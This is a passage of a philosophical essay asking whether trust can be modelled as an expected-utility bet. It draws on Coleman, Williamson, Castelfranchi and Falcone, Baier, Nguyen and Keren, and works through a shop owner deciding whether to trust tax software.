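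If trust is a bet, people who like taking risks should also trust more readily. Several studies have looked for this link, mostly without success. In the most thorough one that Nickel and Vaesen discuss, Avner Ben-Ner and Freyr Halldorsson found that none of their measures of risk attitude correlated with any of their measures of trust, though gender and personality did predict trusting behaviour. This counts against the betting view but doesn't refute it. Measures of risk attitude often disagree with one another, and a measure that can't predict how someone will act in a different gamble may fail to predict trust for the same reason.

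### Whether the word "trust" adds anything

The economist Oliver Williamson explained business decisions by calculation, but he thought people should then stop calling them trust. *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1993) discusses an example that Coleman had used. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 to pay for repairs at an Amsterdam shipyard. He telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and a manager there agreed to lend him the money without a contract or paperwork.

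Coleman considered this a clear case of trust and explained it with his rule, saying that the manager made a bet with a positive expected gain. Williamson accepted this kind of explanation and added that Hambros knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him. Some made-up figures illustrate how much the future business might matter. If Hambros stood to earn £10,000 from the loan and lose the whole £200,000 in a default, the shipowner would have to be more than 95% likely to repay. If a satisfied customer would later bring in another £40,000, a chance above 80% would be enough.

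Williamson argued that the manager's estimates and what he stood to gain and lose explain the loan. Adding that the manager trusted the shipowner explains nothing more, and may wrongly suggest a warmer motive. Williamson concluded that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms".

*Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) sets out Williamson's three marks of real trust. The trustor doesn't monitor the other person, is inclined to excuse their lapses, and treats the relationship as all or nothing instead of judging each transaction separately. Someone who keeps calculating would do the opposite, so Williamson confined trust to family, friends and lovers, if it exists even there. He also worried that talk of trust in business would let cynical people exploit innocent ones.

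Cohen accepts that the word "trust" is redundant if it only means a calculated risk. But he notes that Williamson never worked out the banker's expected return. Williamson showed that the loan could have been a sensible bet, but not that the banker made it for that reason.

Cohen also separates trusting from the reasons for it. In his view, to trust someone is to rely on their commitment. A firm that orders parts from a supplier without a contract might be betting that the supplier wants the profit, or it might be relying on the supplier's word, and the transaction would look the same from outside. Even in the second case, the firm's reasons can be as calculating as those Williamson describes, such as the supplier's past deliveries and low price.

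Both motives are often present, and Williamson could then reply that the supplier's commitment makes no difference, because the firm would have placed the order anyway. Cohen answers that the firm has still made itself vulnerable if the market changes, and that it trusts the supplier if it is willing to rely on the commitment in that case. This at least suggests asking the manager at Hambros whether he would have made the loan if he had expected no further business from the shipowner.

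None of this counts against the expected-utility model as an account of the decision to lend. Williamson wanted to keep the calculation and objected only to calling it trust. People who say that the calculation *is* trust have to answer him by explaining what the word adds.

### What lies behind the probability

Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that if trust were only a subjective probability, Williamson would be right to discard the concept of trust. They reply that the probability results from beliefs about the trustee, and that trust consists of these beliefs. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. The father would ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability that the boy will assault her. He wouldn't care about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that starts from a probability can't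 explain why some of these facts matter and others don't.

A decision theorist could answer that no theory of choice tries to explain this, because such theories take their inputs as given. Castelfranchi and Falcone's stronger argument is that two cases with the same probability can call for different decisions. They distinguish doubts about the trustee, such as his ability or willingness, from doubts about the circumstances. A trustor might have complete confidence in someone but think the job is impossible, or think the job is easy but not trust the person to do it.

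Suppose a tax system has an 85% chance of getting the shop owner's next return right. In the first case, she doubts the system. There is a 15% chance that it can't handle businesses like hers and will get her return wrong every year. Otherwise, it will always get it right. In the second case, the system handles businesses like hers perfectly, but some of her records go missing during upload in 15% of years.

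If she has only one return to file, she should refuse in both cases, because trusting the system is worth 200 less on average than doing the return herself. But suppose she files ten returns over the next ten years and always finds out about a mistake before the next return is due.

| | The doubt is about the system | The doubt is about the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next return is right | 85% | 85% |
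| Average gain from trusting it once | −200 | −200 |
| Average gain from trusting it for ten years, or until it fails if the fault is permanent | +2,860 | −2,000 |
| Average gain from trusting it once after checking the upload, at a cost of 30 | −230 | +370 |

In the first case she should try the system, because she can stop after one bad year if it fails, and otherwise gains 400 in each of the ten years. In the second case a success in one year is no evidence about the next, so she would go on losing money. She can solve this by checking that all her records have arrived, which would be a waste of effort in the first case.

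Castelfranchi and Falcone are right that equal probabilities can call for different decisions and different remedies. Still, expected utility was enough to work out what the shop owner should do in each case, once the comparison included the later years and the option of checking the upload. They show that one probability is too little information, which is a reason to add detail to the model rather than abandon it. But adding that detail requires knowing what the shop owner believes about the system and her records, and these beliefs are the "mental ingredients" that Castelfranchi and Falcone say a bare probability leaves out.

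They also suggest that two people might decide differently even about a single return, with nothing to learn or check. One might accept bad luck but refuse to depend on an incompetent bookkeeper, even if the odds were the same. The model could represent this by treating some failures as worse than others, but it might then be able to explain any choice after the fact.

### Disappointment and betrayal

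Even a full account of the trustor's beliefs may not fully explain trust. Suppose a lecturer notices that a colleague walks past his door at five to twelve every day, and he starts using this as his signal to leave for class. If she doesn't come by one day, he may be late, but he can't blame her as he could if she had promised to knock and forgotten. Nguyen uses this example in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* to explain Annette Baier's distinction between reliance and trust. In Baier's view, the lecturer merely relies on his colleague in the first case but trusts her when she has promised, and the sign of this trust is that he could feel betrayed.

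In both cases, the colleague might be equally likely to appear, and the lecturer might lose just as much if the colleague didn't. Nickel and Vaesen explain how the cases differ with a distinction from Richard Holton and other philosophers. A *predictive* expectation is a belief about what someone will do, while a *normative* expectation is a judgment about what they ought to do, which makes blame appropriate if they don't do it.

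The probability p in Coleman's rule is only a predictive expectation. A modeller can subtract utility for the pain of betrayal, which experimenters have tried to measure through the betrayal premium. But this adjustment represents how bad the trustor would feel, not whether she would be right to blame anyone. If the shop owner hired a bookkeeper and he rushed her return, she might feel just as hurt whether he had promised to be careful or she had only imagined the promise. Her payoffs would be the same, but she would have a legitimate complaint only if he had promised.

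Philosophers disagree about what the trustor expects of the trustee. Baier thought it was goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to do what is expected of him. Katherine Hawley, like Cohen, bases trust on commitment. This explains the lecturer's case well, because the two versions differ only in the promise.

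A right to complain isn't enough to show that there was trust, though. A bookkeeper who breaks his promise wrongs even a customer who expected him to cheat and double-checked everything. To trust him, a customer must also rely on his promise. If she does, her attitude includes a demand that he keep it as well as a forecast of whether he will, and no choice of probabilities and payoffs can turn one into the other. She can therefore still decide whether to hire him by comparing expected utilities, but the comparison doesn't fully describe how she regards him.

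### Whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

If trust requires a commitment or goodwill, the shop owner can't trust a tax program that has neither. Baier held that we can at most rely on objects. This would make the expected-utility model a better fit for machines than for people. The model leaves out moral claims, which doesn't matter if nobody can have a moral claim on a piece of software.

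The tax system's maker can make promises even if the system can't. Nguyen discusses Sanford Goldberg's view that we can hold designers to account when their products fail us. On this view, a person who feels betrayed by her phone is really blaming the company that made it.

Suppose the maker again offers to cover any penalty for 150, but the shop owner thinks there is only a 90% chance that it would keep its word. The system is right 95% of the time, which leaves her with 850. If it makes a mistake, she ends up with −150 if the company pays and −3,150 if it doesn't. On average, using the system is worth

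0.95 × 850 + 0.05 × (0.9 × −150 + 0.1 × −3,150) = 785

She should therefore still use the system, since doing the return herself is worth 600. But the two probabilities represent different relationships, because she relies on the program but trusts the company. If the program makes a mistake, a tool has failed her, whereas if the company then refuses to pay, it has broken its word. The calculation treats both failures the same way, which is fine for deciding what to do but means that it doesn't distinguish reliance from trust.

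Nguyen thinks that trust in machines can't always be trust in their designers, partly because even the developers of machine-learning systems often don't understand or control how the systems work. This seems a weak reason, since a company can take responsibility for a product it doesn't fully understand, and a customer can blame it for selling one. His other reason is more convincing. A climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope wants to know whether that rope is still sound after years of use, not what its manufacturer intended.

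People can also trust the operators of a technology and the institutions around it. Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, call this *system trust*. People buy appliances from strangers because a company backs the warranty, and houses because the state will enforce the contract. Cohen would say that a buyer who depends on an enforceable contract doesn't trust the seller. Both descriptions can be right, because the buyer may trust the courts so that she doesn't have to trust the seller. Similarly, a shop owner who knew nothing about a tax program might use it because a regulator had approved it. Her p would then depend mainly on how well the regulator does its job.

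Nguyen goes further and argues that people can trust the object itself. Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and people who have lived through earthquakes say they can no longer trust the ground. We also say that our memory or our trembling hands betrayed us. In his view, when we trust an object we make it part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like the failure of a part of ourselves, even though the object has done nothing morally wrong.

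Nguyen's examples show a real difference in behaviour. A runner has to rely on the ground both in a muddy field and on a good road, but she tests each step in the field and runs on the road without thinking about it. Baier's distinction between reliance and trust doesn't capture this difference, because the ground has made no commitment in either case. How people talk about objects isn't strong evidence that they trust them, because people also say that the weather cheated them out of a holiday.

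### Trusting as no longer asking

Nguyen calls the runner's attitude to the good road an *unquestioning attitude* and argues that it is one form of trust, alongside the kind directed at people. Trusting something in this sense means relying on it without considering whether it will fail. For example, a person who trusts her online calendar in this way goes to the appointments it lists without questioning them. The attitude is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and persists despite an occasional doubt.

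Sociologists reached a similar idea much earlier. Lewis and Weigert argued that people don't have the time or resources to predict everything that might happen, and that trust lets them act anyway. In their words, "to trust is to live as if certain rationally possible futures will not occur". Evidence can bring someone to the point of trusting, but she trusts only when she no longer wants more evidence. They call this step a leap. Guido Möllering, whom Nickel and Vaesen discuss, sees such a leap in patients who agree to an operation after they have stopped weighing its benefits and risks.

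In an expected-utility calculation, a 1% chance of losing 3,600 takes 36 off the average value of using the tax system. Someone who has made the leap doesn't count that possible loss. She might make the same choice without doing the comparison, since the 99% system is worth using unchecked whether or not the 36 is subtracted.

In *Trust and belief*, the philosopher Arnon Keren (2014) describes what could justify such an attitude. He argues that reasons for trust are *pre-emptive*, an idea he takes from Joseph Raz. We weigh most reasons against one another, but a pre-emptive reason replaces others. If two neighbours agree to let an arbitrator settle a dispute about a fence, his decision gives them a reason to stop arguing rather than another argument to weigh. In a later chapter, Keren describes trusting as declining to take precautions against the trustee's failure. The trustor's belief that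 the trustee is trustworthy gives her a reason not to rely on other evidence about whether he will do what she trusts him to do.

So Keren's trustor has to believe something about the trustee, while Nguyen's only has to stop questioning whether to rely on it. Both hold that a trustor who weighs the risk again each time isn't trusting. Suppose two shop owners use the 99% system and neither checks its work. One estimates its reliability every spring and decides each time that a check isn't worth 60, while the other hasn't thought about it for years. On both accounts, the first owner is still deciding whether to rely on the system, and only the second could be said to trust it.

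If this is right, giving people more information about risks may not make them more trusting, because it prompts them to keep weighing those risks. Nickel and Vaesen cite O'Neill's observation that greater openness in the British health system hadn't increased trust. The observation fits the idea but doesn't prove it, since openness can also reveal failures that patients are right to worry about.

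The danger of the unquestioning attitude is that a user who never asks whether the tax system is reliable won't notice when it gets worse. Nguyen and Keren may still have described trust correctly, since trust can be unwise. But their accounts leave open when someone should stop asking, and expected utility may help to answer that.

### When it pays not to calculate

A defender of the betting view can say that trustors calculate without noticing. Nickel and Vaesen attribute this suggestion to T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng, and contrast it with Eric Uslaner's example of a fruit stand owner who leaves the stand unattended and expects strangers to pay for what they take. Suppose the fruit is worth 200 a day and an attendant would cost 80. The owner earns more by leaving the stand unattended if customers pay for more than 60% of the fruit, and perhaps the owner worked this out unconsciously.

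The suggestion that the owner is making a hidden calculation is hard to test unless it comes with a prediction. If he were, we would expect him to hire an attendant when payments fell to 50%. If he went on trusting people because he thought it was the right way to treat them, that would count against the suggestion.

A better reply is to accept that trustors stop calculating and argue that this can be a good bet. Suppose the tax system is normally right 99% of the time, but each year's update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that lowers this to 65%. The shop owner could read reviews of the new version every spring and learn of any fault, but this would take time worth 30 to her. If there is a fault, finding out gains her 1,000 on average, because she would do the return herself, which is worth 600 to her, instead of letting the system file it, which is worth −400. The reviews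 are therefore worth only 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 a year, so she is better off by 10 a year if she doesn't read them.

She should start reading reviews again if the chance of a fault rises above 3%, perhaps because another customer tells her about a mistake. A good policy of not asking therefore has to include some idea of when to ask again. Nguyen's account allows for this, since someone with an unquestioning attitude can start to ask questions. He also defends the attitude as a reasonable strategy for people who can't examine everything they depend on, which is close to the reply.

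On this reply, expected utility can still be used to judge whether the attitude is sensible, but the attitude itself is not a comparison of expected utilities. The shop owner saves effort only if she stops thinking about the question. If she worked out every spring whether the chance of a fault was above 3%, she would be doing much of the work the policy was meant to spare her. Cohen's distinction also applies here, because her reasons for adopting the attitude can be calculating even though the attitude isn't.

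One objection is that practical gains and losses are the wrong kind of reasons for trust. Nickel and Vaesen discuss Pamela Hieronymi's argument that trusting someone means concluding that he is trustworthy. Suppose someone offered the shop owner 500 to trust the 85% system. She would have a good reason to let it file her return, but no more reason than before to think it reliable. Similarly, the time it takes to read reviews is a reason to stop reading them, but it is not evidence of the system's reliability.

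In practice the two kinds of reason usually go together. Not asking is a good policy only because serious faults are rare, and their rarity is also evidence that the system is reliable. But when inquiry is very burdensome, it makes sense not to investigate even a system whose reliability is doubtful. Hieronymi could then say that the shop owner has a good policy but doesn't trust the system, and that seems right.

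Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, rejects this whole form of explanation. He argues that people act *out of* trust rather than for some end, so a desired result can't be enough to explain why they trust. This is plausible for a man who lends his brother money without asking what he will get out of it, but less plausible for the shop owner, who wants her tax return filed and would drop the system if it stopped being useful.

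### Deciding, trusting and having no choice

The arguments from Williamson, from betrayal and from the unquestioning attitude don't undermine the comparison as a model of the decision to rely on someone. Castelfranchi and Falcone's argument improves that model by showing which beliefs it must include. None of the four arguments gives the shop owner a reason to let an 85% system file a single return unchecked when her threshold is 90%.

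The expected-utility comparison is a much worse model of the attitude of trust. It comes closest when someone is still making up her mind about a stranger or a new machine and has no moral claim on it. If she is relying on a promise, the comparison leaves out what she thinks the other party owes her. She also no longer makes the comparison once she has stopped asking questions. People can still call it "trust", but the word then refers to a decision they can make with or without the attitude.

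In some cases, comparing expected utilities describes neither the decision to trust nor the attitude of trust. A small child trusts her parents without having decided to, and she has no outside option to compare with trusting them. Nickel and Vaesen discuss the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's theory that human cooperation began with shared child care, when mothers let relatives and others close to them hold and feed their babies. On this theory, people first learned to trust within families and later extended that trust to strangers. Even if trust evolved this way, people today could still trust by making bets. But theorists who start with two strangers and a sum of money would be using an unusual case as their model for all trust.
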